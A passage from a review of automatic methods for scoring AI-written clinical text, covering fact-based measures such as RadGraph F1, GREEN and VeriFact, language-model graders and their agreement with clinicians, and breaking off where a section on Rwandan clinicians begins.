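MEDCON gives GPT-4's note and the raw transcript nearly the same score, because the transcript mentions most of the concepts that belong in the note and MEDCON counts repeated concepts only once. But MEDCON scores the other patient's note much lower than the transcript, while ROUGE-1 scores it higher, presumably because notes share so many stock phrases. MEDCON is therefore better than ROUGE-1 for detecting content about the wrong patient, but it is a poor check on whether the text is a usable summary.

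### Findings and their relations

RadGraph F1 scores radiology reports on clinical entities, such as findings and body parts, and on the relations between them. According to *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*, a trained program first turns each report into a graph, with the entities as nodes and the relations as edges. The measure then calculates one F1 for the entities and another for the relations, and averages the two.

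Suppose the reference is "Small nodule in the right lung" and the AI text is "Small nodule in the left lung". Each text has four entities: "small", "nodule", "lung" and the side ("right" or "left"). Three of them match, for an F1 of 0.75. Each text also has three relations, since "small" describes the nodule, the nodule is in the lung, and the side describes the lung. Two of these match, for an F1 of 0.67. The average is 0.71, a high score for a report with an error that could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong lung.

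RadGraph also labels each finding as present, absent or uncertain, so it can detect a missing "no". In the embolism example, the embolism is absent in the reference and present in the false sentence, so the two do not match. But RadGraph F1 also requires the same wording, so "PE" does not match "embolism". The false sentence would score about 0.25, since "pulmonary" still matches, and the correct one would score 0.

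The program that builds the graphs makes mistakes. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* puts the program's F1 at about 0.73 to 0.82 on reports with known answers. Because of these mistakes, a perfectly faithful report would score well below 1 if it were worded differently from the reference. The paper concludes this about any perfectly faithful report, but two identical texts produce identical graphs, mistakes included. Chest X-ray systems typically score between 0.15 and 0.49, and no validated threshold exists.

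Such programs may also do worse on reports from a new source. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* reports this problem with CheXbert, a related program that looks for 14 findings in chest X-ray reports. CheXbert's performance varied on the study's data, so the researchers built a second labelling tool.

RadCliQ combines several scores into one. Its developers chose the weights so that the combined score would be as close as possible to the number of errors radiologists counted in AI reports. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* lists the component scores as BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and a similarity score from CheXbert. *Faithful AI in Medicine* lists only BLEU and RadGraph F1, so studies should state which formula they used.

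Both reviews report that RadCliQ agreed with radiologists better than the individual scores did. However, RadCliQ gives a report a bad score because earlier reports with similar overlap scores contained many errors. It does not look for errors in the report itself, so it cannot show a developer which finding is wrong.

### Listing the errors in a report

GREEN uses a language model to find the errors. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a model to compare an AI report with a radiologist's report and list six types of error:

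- a false finding
- a missing finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that is not in the reference
- a missing comparison with an earlier scan

The model explains each error, classes it as clinically significant or insignificant, and counts the findings that match. The score is:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

A report with four matched findings and one significant error scores 4/5, or 0.80. With eight matched findings and the same error, it would score 0.89, although the error would be just as dangerous to the patient. A report with no matched findings scores 0.

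Ostmeier and colleagues trained GREEN on 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports labelled by GPT-4, so the model learned to reproduce GPT-4's labelling of errors. To test whether radiologists agree with that labelling, the team used an existing set of 200 report pairs in which six radiologists had counted the errors. The table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between each measure and the radiologists' total counts.

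| Measure | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | 0.25–0.43 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.40–0.56 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.48–0.63 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.49–0.63 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.55–0.66 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.56–0.69 |

GREEN did best, but only slightly better than ROUGE-L, which just matches words in the same order. The paper's text also gives RadGraph F1 a lower correlation, 0.47, which makes GREEN's lead look larger. The test was not quite fair to GREEN, because the radiologists' totals included insignificant errors, which its score ignores. When Ostmeier and colleagues added up all the errors the model had listed, the correlation was 0.79. They report the correlation among radiologists as 0.81 in one place and 0.48 to 0.64 in another, so it is unclear how close the model came to an expert.

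In a second test, two radiologists each chose the better of two AI reports for 100 X-rays. Ostmeier and colleagues excluded the cases on which the radiologists disagreed. In the rest, GREEN gave the preferred report the higher score 62% of the time, with a 95% interval of 49% to 75%, so it may have done no better than chance. The width of the interval implies that only about half the cases remained. If so, the radiologists agreed about as often as they would have by chance, and their choices were a weak standard for judging any measure.

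GREEN also did poorly on other types of scan. On 15 pairs of abdominal CT reports, which averaged 9.2 significant errors per pair, its error counts were off by 5.3 on average. Further training on other types of scan reduced this to 3.1. A hospital therefore has to test such a model on each new kind of document before using it.

### Checking statements against the patient's record

The measures described so far need a reference text, which hospitals rarely have in daily use, so researchers have also tried comparing AI summaries directly with the source notes. Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023) tested early scores of this kind in *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*. The scores correlated fairly well with annotators' judgments, but they depended too much on how closely a summary copied the notes. Most worked best when comparing one summary sentence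 at a time with a few relevant passages from the notes.

VeriFact, a Stanford system, makes the same narrow comparison with a much more capable model. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe four steps:

1. The system splits the AI text into statements, which are either whole sentences or "atomic claims", simple sentences that each make a single assertion.
2. It splits all the notes in the patient's record in the same way and stores the pieces in a searchable database.
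3. For each statement, it retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant pieces.
4. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, compares the statement with those pieces and labels it.

VeriFact labels a statement "supported" if the record fully backs it, "not supported" if the record contradicts it or backs only part of it, and "not addressed" if the record does not mention it. In one example, the AI summary attributed a patient's intubation to worsening septic shock. VeriFact labelled this "not supported" because the nurses had written that the intubation was for a procedure. MEDCON would probably have missed the error, since the patient did have septic shock and a breathing tube.

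To test the system, Chung and colleagues took the records of 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital data from Boston. Each patient had two accounts of the same hospital stay, one by the treating clinician and one by Llama, which together yielded 13,290 statements. Three clinicians from a group of 25 searched the patient's notes and labelled each statement. This work took 1,618 hours in total, or about two and a half minutes per label.

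The majority label became the reference answer. For 478 statements, all three clinicians chose different labels, so two more clinicians labelled them independently. If those two also disagreed, they discussed the statement with a third until they reached a consensus.

### What the 93.2% means

The published version appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. According to HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026), VeriFact's judgments matched the clinicians' on 93.2% of statements, while agreement among clinicians was at most 88.5%. In their review *Artificial Authority*, Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026) use the preprint's slightly lower figure of 92.7% and conclude that such systems can match or exceed the average clinician.

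The 88.5% is how often two clinicians gave the same label, and the 93.2% is how often VeriFact matched the consensus. A consensus contains fewer slips than one clinician's labels, so it is easier to agree with. The 88.5% also applies to atomic claims from AI text, while the preprint's 92.7% applies to whole sentences, on which clinicians agreed 84.7% of the time. HLTH does not specify which kind of statement the 93.2% covers.

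A fairer comparison would be with an additional clinician who was not part of the consensus. Nobody reports how often such a clinician would match the consensus, but it can be estimated. If there are only two labels and each clinician is right about 93.9% of the time, with independent mistakes, two clinicians agree on 0.939² + 0.061², or 88.5%, of claims. The majority of three is right about 99% of the time, so an additional clinician would match it on about 93% of claims. If all the disagreement instead came from claims so ambiguous that clinicians were in effect guessing, the additional clinician would match the majority on only 88.5%.

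| Statements from AI text | Two clinicians | Additional clinician and consensus (estimated) | VeriFact and consensus (preprint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.5–93% | 88.8% |
| Sentences | 84.7% | 85–90% | 92.7% |

On this estimate, VeriFact did somewhat better than a typical clinician on sentences, but no better and perhaps worse on atomic claims. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), the final release of the data, lists 54 configurations of the system, and the VeriFact figures come from the best one. Picking it on the same patients makes the result look a little better than it would be on new ones.

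Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how well VeriFact finds errors, because most statements in the AI summaries were supported. If 90% are supported, a program that approves everything would match the consensus 90% of the time. One of the top configurations never labelled a sentence from an AI summary "not addressed", the label that would cover an invented claim. It may have labelled such sentences "not supported" instead, which would still alert a clinician. Chung and colleagues found that VeriFact tended to do this, and that its agreement improved when they merged the two negative labels.

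The clinicians' labels are least reliable for errors. When at least one of the three labelled a statement "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time. The figure is low partly because a two-to-one split always counts as 33% agreement. But the published counts imply that all three clinicians chose "not supported" for only about one in fifteen of these statements. Most of the errors in the reference answers therefore rest on a split vote, so when VeriFact disagrees with one, it isn't clear which label is wrong.

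VeriFact did worse on the accounts written by clinicians, with about 79% agreement even after the merging. The treating clinicians had talked to the patients and read notes that MIMIC-III lacks, so they included facts that VeriFact could not look up. Chung and colleagues warn that its performance may also drop when a clinician edits an AI draft, because the edits can add such facts. Hospitals would therefore do best to run the check before the clinician edits the draft.

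A program can check answers to general medical questions against medical documents, since there is no patient record to compare them with. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, a model splits an answer into single facts and uses retrieved passages to label each one true or false. It then rewrites the false ones, for up to three rounds. This may improve the answer, but a team shouldn't use the same checker to grade the result, because the rewriting continues until the checker labels every fact true or the rounds run out.

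### Negation and rewording

A fact-based measure should give a reworded text a high score and a text with reversed facts a low one. *AgentsEval* (Fu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 chest CT reports. Its system first lists criteria from the reference reports, such as nodule size. It then extracts the value of each criterion from the reference report and the text being scored, and gives 1 point for the same value, 0.5 for a similar one and 0 for a different one. The table shows average scores out of 100 for the findings section.

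| Change to the report | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | AgentsEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough rewording, same meaning | 49.4 | 89.2 | 96.5 |
| Slight changes of meaning | 91.3 | 97.9 | 76.6 |
| About 90% of statements reversed or contradicted | 64.7 | 92.2 | 10.6 |

ROUGE-1 and BERTScore both rank the contradicted reports above the reworded ones, while AgentsEval ranks them far below, which is good evidence that checking facts can solve the problem of negation. AgentsEval penalized rewording more in the impression, the report's conclusion, where reworded versions scored only about 80. It also takes its criteria largely from the reference reports, so it may have no criterion for an unusual finding that a model invents.

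### Timing and context

Timing is harder to check, because a statement such as "The patient needs oxygen" may be correct for the day of admission and wrong for the day of discharge. MEDCON does not use dates. VeriFact gives its language model the date and time of each note, but the results were about as good when Chung and colleagues sorted the facts by relevance instead of by time. They suspect that the model made little use of the order of events. *DOSSIER fact checking in electronic health records while preserving patient privacy* instead uses a program that queries the record to check claims such as whether something happened within the past 12 hours. This works better for laboratory values and drug doses, which hospitals store with exact times, than for events that appear only in free text.

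Splitting a text into single claims can also remove the context that made them true. If a note reads "Start a blood thinner if the scan shows a clot", the claim "The patient should start a blood thinner" leaves out the condition. Chung and colleagues give a real example. An AI summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several diagnoses that the tests had ruled out, including an infection around the eye. The program produced the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, although a heart ultrasound does not examine the eye.

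Whole sentences preserve more context than atomic claims, but a sentence that contains both a true claim and a false one gets only one label. Sentences in clinicians' notes are also often fragments. Chung and colleagues found that 19.8% of sentences from these notes were too vague or incomplete to be true or false, compared with 0.4% of atomic claims from the same texts. Atomic claims are therefore probably the better unit for clinicians' notes. The choice is less clear for AI text, which rarely contains fragments.

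### Errors in the chart

VeriFact treats the record as true, so, like the PDSQI-9, it accepts errors copied from the chart. It may also reject a correction. For example, an old note might wrongly list a penicillin allergy that an allergist later rules out. If the summary correctly reports that the allergy was ruled out, VeriFact may still retrieve the old note from the database and label the statement "not supported".

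The system can also reject a true statement if it fails to retrieve the evidence for it. Agreement with the clinicians was still rising at 50 retrieved passages, the most the team's computers could handle. A patient new to the hospital has few notes, so the system would mark much of a correct summary as "not addressed".

### Trivial and dangerous omissions

VeriFact cannot detect omissions, because it checks only statements that are in the text. Measures that calculate recall do detect them, but usually weight all omissions equally. In the pneumonia example, leaving out the penicillin allergy lowers recall by 0.2, as would leaving out that the patient had no fever. GREEN separates significant errors from insignificant ones, but it counts an overlooked collapsed lung the same as any other significant error.

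McKinney and colleagues suggest the Tversky index for cases in which leaving something out is worse than adding something, or the reverse:

Tversky index = matches / (matches + *a* × additions + *b* × omissions)

With *a* and *b* both at 0.5, the score equals F1. The pneumonia summary has three matches, one addition and two omissions, so it scores 3 / (3 + 0.5 + 1), or 0.67. If a hospital considers omissions more serious and sets *a* to 0.2 and *b* to 0.8, the score drops to 0.63. But *b* applies equally to every omission, so omitting the allergy lowers the score no more than omitting the fever.

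Giving each fact its own weight solves this. If the allergy has a weight of 5 and the other four facts a weight of 1, recall for the pneumonia summary falls from 0.60 to 3/9, or 0.33. If the summary left out the fever instead of the allergy and still had the wrong X-ray date, recall would be 7/9, or 0.78. AgentsEval allows such weights but sets them all to 1 by default. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians choose the key facts a summary must contain, and several language models vote on whether each one is there. A missing allergy then counts against the summary because a clinician listed it, but someone has to write a list for every patient in the test.

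## Language models as graders

A model grader is a language model that applies a rubric to another model's text. It can judge qualities that a list of facts leaves out, such as whether a summary is well organized or suits its reader. Researchers have taken up the method quickly. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 7 healthcare studies from 2024 that used it, 81 from 2025, and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

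### What the grader receives and returns

The grader gets its task as written instructions, called a prompt. For *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, the Wisconsin team behind the PDSQI-9 rubric gave the grader the same material it gave its physicians: the patient's notes, the AI summary, the specialty of the doctor who would read it, and the rubric with a description of every score. This typically came to about 4,800 words. The grader returned one score per rubric item, in a fixed format that another program could read.

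The team found that the grader was only as good as the rubric. For instance, an item's name has to match its scale, so the paper warns against calling an item "Implausible" if a score of 5 means the text is highly plausible.

A model grading answers to general medical questions has no patient record to check them against, so it relies on its training unless someone supplies a reference answer. Zhao and colleagues tested grading with and without a reference on their answers about rare lymphatic diseases. GPT-4's rank correlation with the specialists was 0.758 with a reference answer and 0.69 without one (the paper's text gives 0.66). For a small DeepSeek model, the correlation fell from 0.506 with a reference to 0.183 without one. A weak grader evidently needs the reference much more, presumably because it knows less about rare diseases.

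### Prompts, sample grades and training

Prompt wording mattered less for strong models than for weak ones. Zhao and colleagues tried four prompts, from a bare request for a score to a full definition of accuracy with a description of each grade. With reference answers, the correlations for GPT-4 and GPT-4o stayed between 0.699 and 0.761, while those for the open-weight models varied more.

A prompt can also include sample grades, which are earlier summaries with physicians' scores. The Wisconsin team tried this and also trained two of the models on physicians' scores. The table shows the ICC between each grader and the physicians.

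| Grader | No samples | With samples | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.803 | 0.818 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.730 | 0.698 | |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 0.733 | 0.698 | 0.746 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.332 | 0.004 | 0.560 |

Samples helped only o3-mini, and only slightly. Llama was given a single sample, and its scores then fell to a median of three points below the physicians' and no longer agreed with theirs.

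The training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to reproduce the physicians' scores. In the second, it learned to prefer the physicians' median scores for each summary over the same scores raised by one point, which was meant to make it less lenient. One run of both stages took 84 hours on two expensive graphics processors. Training helped Llama a great deal but Mixtral hardly at all. Choosing a better model was more effective, since o3-mini did best without this training.

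o3-mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. In one example, GPT-4o praised a summary's "excellent synthesis" and gave it a 5. o3-mini noticed that the summary only grouped its statements loosely and set no priorities for the emergency doctor who would read it. It gave a 2, the same as the physicians' median.

### Repeated runs and model panels

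A language model can give the same text different scores on different runs. Zhao and colleagues ran each grader 50 times with its randomness set as low as possible. The four open-weight models gave identical scores every time, and GPT-4 nearly did. GPT-4o was mostly stable, but its scores varied for one answer about whether a rare disease is hereditary. Specialists had given this answer a 5, while GPT-4o gave it a 5 in 52% of runs, a 3 in 14% and a 1 in 34%. As when physicians are divided, the mean (about 3.4) doesn't show the split, so a hospital should send texts with such a wide spread to a clinician.

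Repeating a run reduces a grader's random error but not its bias. A panel of models can also cancel out biases if its members don't share them. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, ten models voted on whether key facts were present in a summary. The panel's kappa against the majority of seven physicians was 0.81, higher than any single model's, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The 95% intervals overlap widely (0.66 to 0.92 for the panel, 0.49 to 0.83 for the physician), so the panel may not be better than a single physician. A cheaper panel of three models also passed the paper's test of being no worse than a single physician.

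*MedHELM*, a Stanford benchmark published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, grades free-text tasks by averaging the scores given by a panel of three language models. Clinicians graded 56 of the texts to check the panel. The ICC was 0.47 between the panel and the clinicians, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. *MedHELM* concludes that the panel is a valid substitute for clinicians.

| Texts | Panel | Between clinicians | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
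|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 visit notes | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 25 answers to medical questions | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| All 56 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

The results by type of text do not support that conclusion. On visit notes, the panel did worse than the clinicians and even ROUGE-L. On medical questions, BERTScore did slightly better than the panel. With so few texts, all these differences could be due to chance, and the interval for the panel's 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69.

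Panel members can also discuss a text before settling on a score. The Wisconsin team had one copy of o3-mini argue for high scores and another for low scores, while a third made the decision. The ICC was 0.768, lower than for o3-mini alone. For one summary, o3-mini alone gave organization a 3, the same as the physicians' median, because one event was out of sequence. In the discussion, even the copy assigned to argue for low scores proposed a 5, and the third copy accepted it. The one advantage of discussion was that the errors fell more evenly above and below the physicians' scores, but it took three times as long and cost three times as much.

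### How close the PDSQI-9 grader came to physicians

The best result in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* is an ICC of 0.818 between the physicians' median score for each item and the median of seven o3-mini runs, measured on 40 summaries set aside for testing. Each run took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents. A physician took ten minutes, at an estimated cost of $50.

The ICC of 0.818, like the physicians' own ICC of 0.867, measures the reliability of averaged scores. Here the average is of two sets, the physicians' median and the model's. For one set, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.818 / (2 − 0.818), or 0.69, which is close to the study's alpha of 0.677.

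The ICC for a single physician was only about 0.57, which is too low a benchmark for the model because, as with VeriFact, a group's combined judgment is easier to match than one physician's. If seven physicians grade every summary, the reliability of their average is about 0.90. An eighth physician's scores would then correlate with that average at about √(0.57 × 0.90), or 0.72. On this estimate, o3-mini agreed with the group about as well as one more physician would have.

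This is a good result for the rubric as a whole, but it may not hold for accuracy. The confidence interval (0.772 to 0.854) is narrow enough to imply about 300 pairs of scores, so the team must have pooled all the rubric's items. Some of the agreement therefore comes from differences between items. Both physicians and models will usually give high scores for comprehensibility and low ones for missing citations, even if they disagree about which summaries contain hallucinations.

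The ICC also doesn't show that o3-mini was somewhat lenient, tending to give the same score as the physicians or one point more. The problem is clearer with Mixtral. Its ICC before training was 0.733, but its alpha was only 0.429 because it typically scored a point too high.

The team also replaced each physician in turn with o3-mini and found no significant change in the group's ICC. That test is not very demanding, because by the same formulas, replacing one of seven physicians with a grader giving random scores would lower the ICC only from about 0.90 to 0.83.

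On a second task, grading lists of diagnoses drawn from a Boston hospital's notes, o3-mini's ICC was 0.710. The team had not trained any model for this task, so the method carries over to another hospital's records, though with somewhat lower agreement.

### Rubrics written for one case

The PDSQI-9 is a general rubric, so the grader has to decide which facts are pertinent for each patient. With a case-specific rubric, the person who wrote it has already made that decision. In OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, and a model marks each criterion as met or unmet.

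The summary for the invented patient with palpitations doubled her metoprolol dose and left out her penicillin allergy. A case-specific rubric for her might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the metoprolol dose as 25 mg twice a day | 5 | No |
| Mentions the penicillin allergy | 5 | No |
| Mentions the cardiology visit within a week | 3 | Yes |
| Avoids repetition | 2 | Yes |

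The summary earns 5 of 15 points, or 33%, which reflects the danger much better than its average of 3.4 out of 5 on the PDSQI-9. The questions are also easier for a model to answer, because it only has to look for a specific dose or allergy. But the rubric covers only what its author foresaw, so a summary that met all four criteria would score 100% even if it also included an instruction for the patient to stop taking her thyroid drug.

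The preferences of whoever writes the criteria also affect the score. *MedHELM* objects that HealthBench's criteria reward exhaustive, cautious answers. Such answers may suit a chatbot that advises patients on its own, but a clinician using an assistant may prefer a short, quick answer.

### The test on 823 visits

The Canvas Medical study by Shah and colleagues, published in April 2026, tested whether a model can both write and apply case-specific rubrics. The study used segments of patient encounters, 736 real and 87 synthetic. For each segment, two clinicians independently compared three to five versions of the AI scribe's note, chose the best and the worst, and wrote a weighted rubric.

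A model then used each rubric to score both notes three times. The team accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest score. Clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, and 3,060 passed. This is a sensible check that a model can apply a rubric as its author intended. The best notes scored a median of 83 points higher than the worst. This was one of the study's main results, but the check largely guaranteed it by excluding rubrics that failed to separate the two notes.

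OpenAI's o3 wrote one rubric per case from the same material, and these rubrics did not have to pass the test. Each of the scribe's seven versions then produced ten notes per case. The scoring model ranked the ten notes three times, using each clinician's rubric and then o3's.

The study compares these rankings with Kendall's tau. Ten notes form 45 pairs, and if there are no ties,

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 45

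A tau of 0.42 means that two rankings put 71% of the pairs in the same order. The table gives the median tau for each version.

| Version | Median score | Two clinicians' rubrics | Clinician's and o3's rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 83.9% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 83.6% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 83.3% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 94.7% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 94.8% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 94.3% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

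For the first four versions, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's clearly less well than a second clinician's did, but for the last three they agreed as well or slightly better. Even o3's largest lead, 0.45 against 0.38, amounts to fewer than two of the 45 pairs.

No clinician ranked the ten notes, and the same scoring model applied every rubric, though Shah and colleagues describe this as agreement between clinicians and a model. If the model missed a wrong dose, all three rankings could contain the same mistake and still agree. The study therefore compares ways of writing rubrics, and its tau values don't show how well a model's grades match a clinician's.

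A rubric cost two cents to write with o3, compared with $29.50 for one written by clinicians, but applying a rubric costs about the same whoever wrote it. Canvas Medical funded the study.

### When scores bunch near the top

The study's most useful finding is that small differences between rubrics can change how notes rank when most of the notes are good, which may affect its own results. From the fifth version on, most notes were good, and at least a quarter of the scores were 100%. Two rubrics that differ by a few points will still rank notes that deserve 40, 60 and 80 points the same way, but they can reverse the order of notes that deserve 94, 96 and 98.

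Shah and colleagues call this ceiling compression. The average tau between clinicians fell from about 0.53 for the first four versions to 0.41 for the last three, while the average between clinicians and o3 rose from 0.38 to 0.44. The clinicians had not become less consistent, since their rubrics were the same throughout. About two thirds of the change in o3's favour came from the drop in agreement between clinicians. A model can more easily match the level of agreement between clinicians when the clinicians' rubrics can barely separate the texts.

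The paper attributes the remaining third to improvement in the model's rubrics. But o3 wrote only 823 rubrics, one per case, so the same rubrics must have been used for all seven versions, and the change must have come from the notes. This may have happened because the later versions still produced a few very bad notes, which any reasonable rubric would rank last. Three quarters of the scores were 80% or higher, but their standard deviation was still about 28 points.

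Shah and colleagues recommend that studies report the spread of scores along with agreement. They also suggest using cheap model-written rubrics for routine tests of new versions, and enough clinician-written rubrics to check the model-written ones.

### A panel that graded diagnoses

*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of physician grades. The 300 cases came from South African public hospitals. For each case, two specialists studied the record, agreed on their own diagnosis, and then scored an AI model's diagnosis from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The specialists also scored 30 diagnoses made by ward doctors.

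A panel of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored the same diagnoses, using the specialists' diagnosis and reasoning as the reference. The panel's score was the mean of the three models' scores. For a human comparison, other specialists rescored 30 of the AI diagnoses from the same limited information as the models. The table gives rank correlations with the first specialists' scores.

| Quality | Average gap between panel and first specialists | Correlation, panel | Correlation, second specialists |
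|---|---|---|---|
| Main diagnosis | −0.89 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Differential diagnosis | −1.27 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Reasoning | −0.99 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | −0.93 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

The differential diagnosis is the list of conditions a doctor considers at the outset. The panel was about a point stricter than the first specialists on every quality, but it ranked the diagnoses more like they did than the second specialists did. The human figures are very uncertain because they rest on only 30 repeated scores, and the interval for the main diagnosis runs from 0.07 to 0.67.

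The study also counted severe errors, in which the first specialists considered a diagnosis dangerous (a safety score of 1 or 2) and another grader scored it at least three points higher. The panel made this error in 4.2% of the dangerous cases (four of about 95) and the second specialists in 16.7%. According to the published case list, the second specialists' rate comes from either one error in six dangerous cases or two in twelve. Rouillard and colleagues call the panel's rate significantly lower, but a conventional test on these counts gives a p-value above 0.1.

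Using three models did little to prevent severe errors. At least one model made such an error in eight cases, and at least two did in five of these. The panel's average was wrong in four cases, while o3 alone was wrong in three. The models were not solely to blame. In one case, the specialists had marked a diagnosis down for missing tuberculosis, although it was on the list. In another, they considered the patient's young age, which the models had not been given.

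The panel's models scored diagnoses by models from their own company at most 0.041 points higher on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Recalibrating a strict grader

If a grader is consistently a point too strict, a team can correct its scores using a sample that clinicians have also graded. Rouillard and colleagues did this with isotonic regression. For each score the model gives, the method finds the average score that clinicians gave the same texts. It then adjusts these averages so that a higher model score never leads to a lower corrected score. The following example uses 200 invented texts.

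| Model's score | Texts | Clinicians' average | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 60 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 30 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 50 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 20 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Clinicians gave an average of 3.3 to the 60 texts the model scored 2, but only 3.0 to the 30 texts it scored 3. The method therefore merges the two groups and assigns both the weighted average, (60 × 3.3 + 30 × 3.0) / 90, or 3.2. When the model later gives a new text a 1, the program records 2.1.

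Rouillard and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each model and each quality on 330 graded diagnoses. They tested it by repeatedly fitting it on four fifths of the diagnoses and applying it to the rest. The correction removed the average gap and reduced the typical error (root mean square) from 1.37 to 1.00 points for the main diagnosis and from 1.67 to 1.33 points for patient safety.

Nearly all of this improvement came from removing the consistent strictness. For the main diagnosis, the typical error before correction was 1.37 points. Its square is 1.88, and the 0.89-point gap accounts for 0.79 of that. Subtracting this leaves 1.09, or a typical error of 1.04 points, close to the 1.00 after the full correction. The correction hardly changed the rank correlations because it cannot reverse the order of two of a model's scores. It makes a grader's average trustworthy but does not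 help the grader tell a safe diagnosis from a dangerous one.

This is enough for comparing systems. The panel's ranking of eight diagnosing models had a tau of 0.78 with the specialists' ranking before the correction and 0.82 after it. But the correction can cause problems when scoring single texts. In the invented example, no corrected score can fall below 2.1, so a hospital that reviews every text scoring below 2 would never receive an alert unless it set a new threshold.

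According to the paper, the corrected panel matched or outperformed the second specialists on every measure. This comparison favours the panel, because the team corrected the models' scores to fit the first specialists but did not correct the second specialists' scores, although doing so would probably have reduced their errors too.

A correction also applies only to the grader and the kind of text it came from. If the developer updates one of the three models, that model may become more lenient, and the old correction would make its scores too high. The hospital would need clinicians to grade a new sample.

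### How often teams check their graders

Li and colleagues reviewed 134 healthcare studies that used language models as graders. In 132 of them, researchers adapted the grader through its prompt. Only 18 studies combined several judgments, and 10 trained the grader. Two thirds of the studies used an OpenAI model.

The review recorded whether each study had compared its grader with experts, but its summary of the results covers at most 36 studies, or 27% of the total. Thirteen studies report percent agreement, 10 report Cohen's kappa and 13 report a correlation, and some may report more than one of these. Some of the other studies may have used different statistics.

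| Statistic | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 13 | 66–96% | 83% |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

The medians look good, but they combine very different tasks, and teams with poor results may be less likely to publish. Li and colleagues found the best agreement on narrow tasks with explicit criteria. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* fits this pattern. Its grader sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories and agreed with physicians on 93.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.852.

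Measured agreement also depends on the choice of human standard. In one study in the review, a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%. The review's search ended in February 2026, so it does not cover later work such as the German audit *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026).

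### The PDSQI-9 grader in use

According to WisBusiness' *UW Health* (2026), a press release of 25 November, hospitals can now get the Wisconsin grader's rubric and the software that applies it for free from Epic's open-source repository, even if they don't use Epic's records. Epic, whose staff helped to build and test the grader, has also added the rubric to its own evaluation tools.

UW Health, the university's health system, uses the rubric to test summarization tools before clinicians get them. It also monitors AI summaries in daily use, where the grader flags poor summaries but does not correct them. A flag is useful even if the grader is only as good as one more physician, because nobody would otherwise read most of these summaries a second time. But a summary without a flag may still be wrong, especially because o3-mini tended to be lenient.

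UW Health also uses the rubric to monitor AI-drafted clinic notes. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* tested the grader only on summaries and lists of diagnoses, and states that other kinds of clinical text need their own validation. Before using the grader on clinic notes, a hospital should therefore have physicians grade a sample of them and compare the physicians' scores with the grader's item by item, starting with accuracy.

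## Whether automatic grading can take a clinician's place

The case for letting a program do the grading has four steps:

1. Clinicians cannot grade enough text.
2. Clinicians disagree, so one clinician's grade is a weak standard.
3. An automatic grader agrees with clinicians as well as they agree with each other.
4. A grader that does so may replace them.

Physicians take ten minutes to grade a summary, so no hospital can have them check everything a model writes, and they disagree enough that a single physician's accuracy score is not very reliable. The case for automatic grading therefore depends on whether automatic graders match clinicians and whether matching them is enough. Several validation studies found that the graders do match clinicians, but mostly on one kind of English text and with one overall agreement figure. Two audits from 2026 compared several graders with clinicians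 on each criterion, and both concluded that the graders could not yet replace clinicians.

### Five graders and six Rwandan clinicians

Williams and colleagues had five models grade the answers written for Rwandan community health workers. Six general practitioners had already scored the same answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Each model received the same prompt, with the rubric, four sample gradings and an instruction not to favour longer answers.

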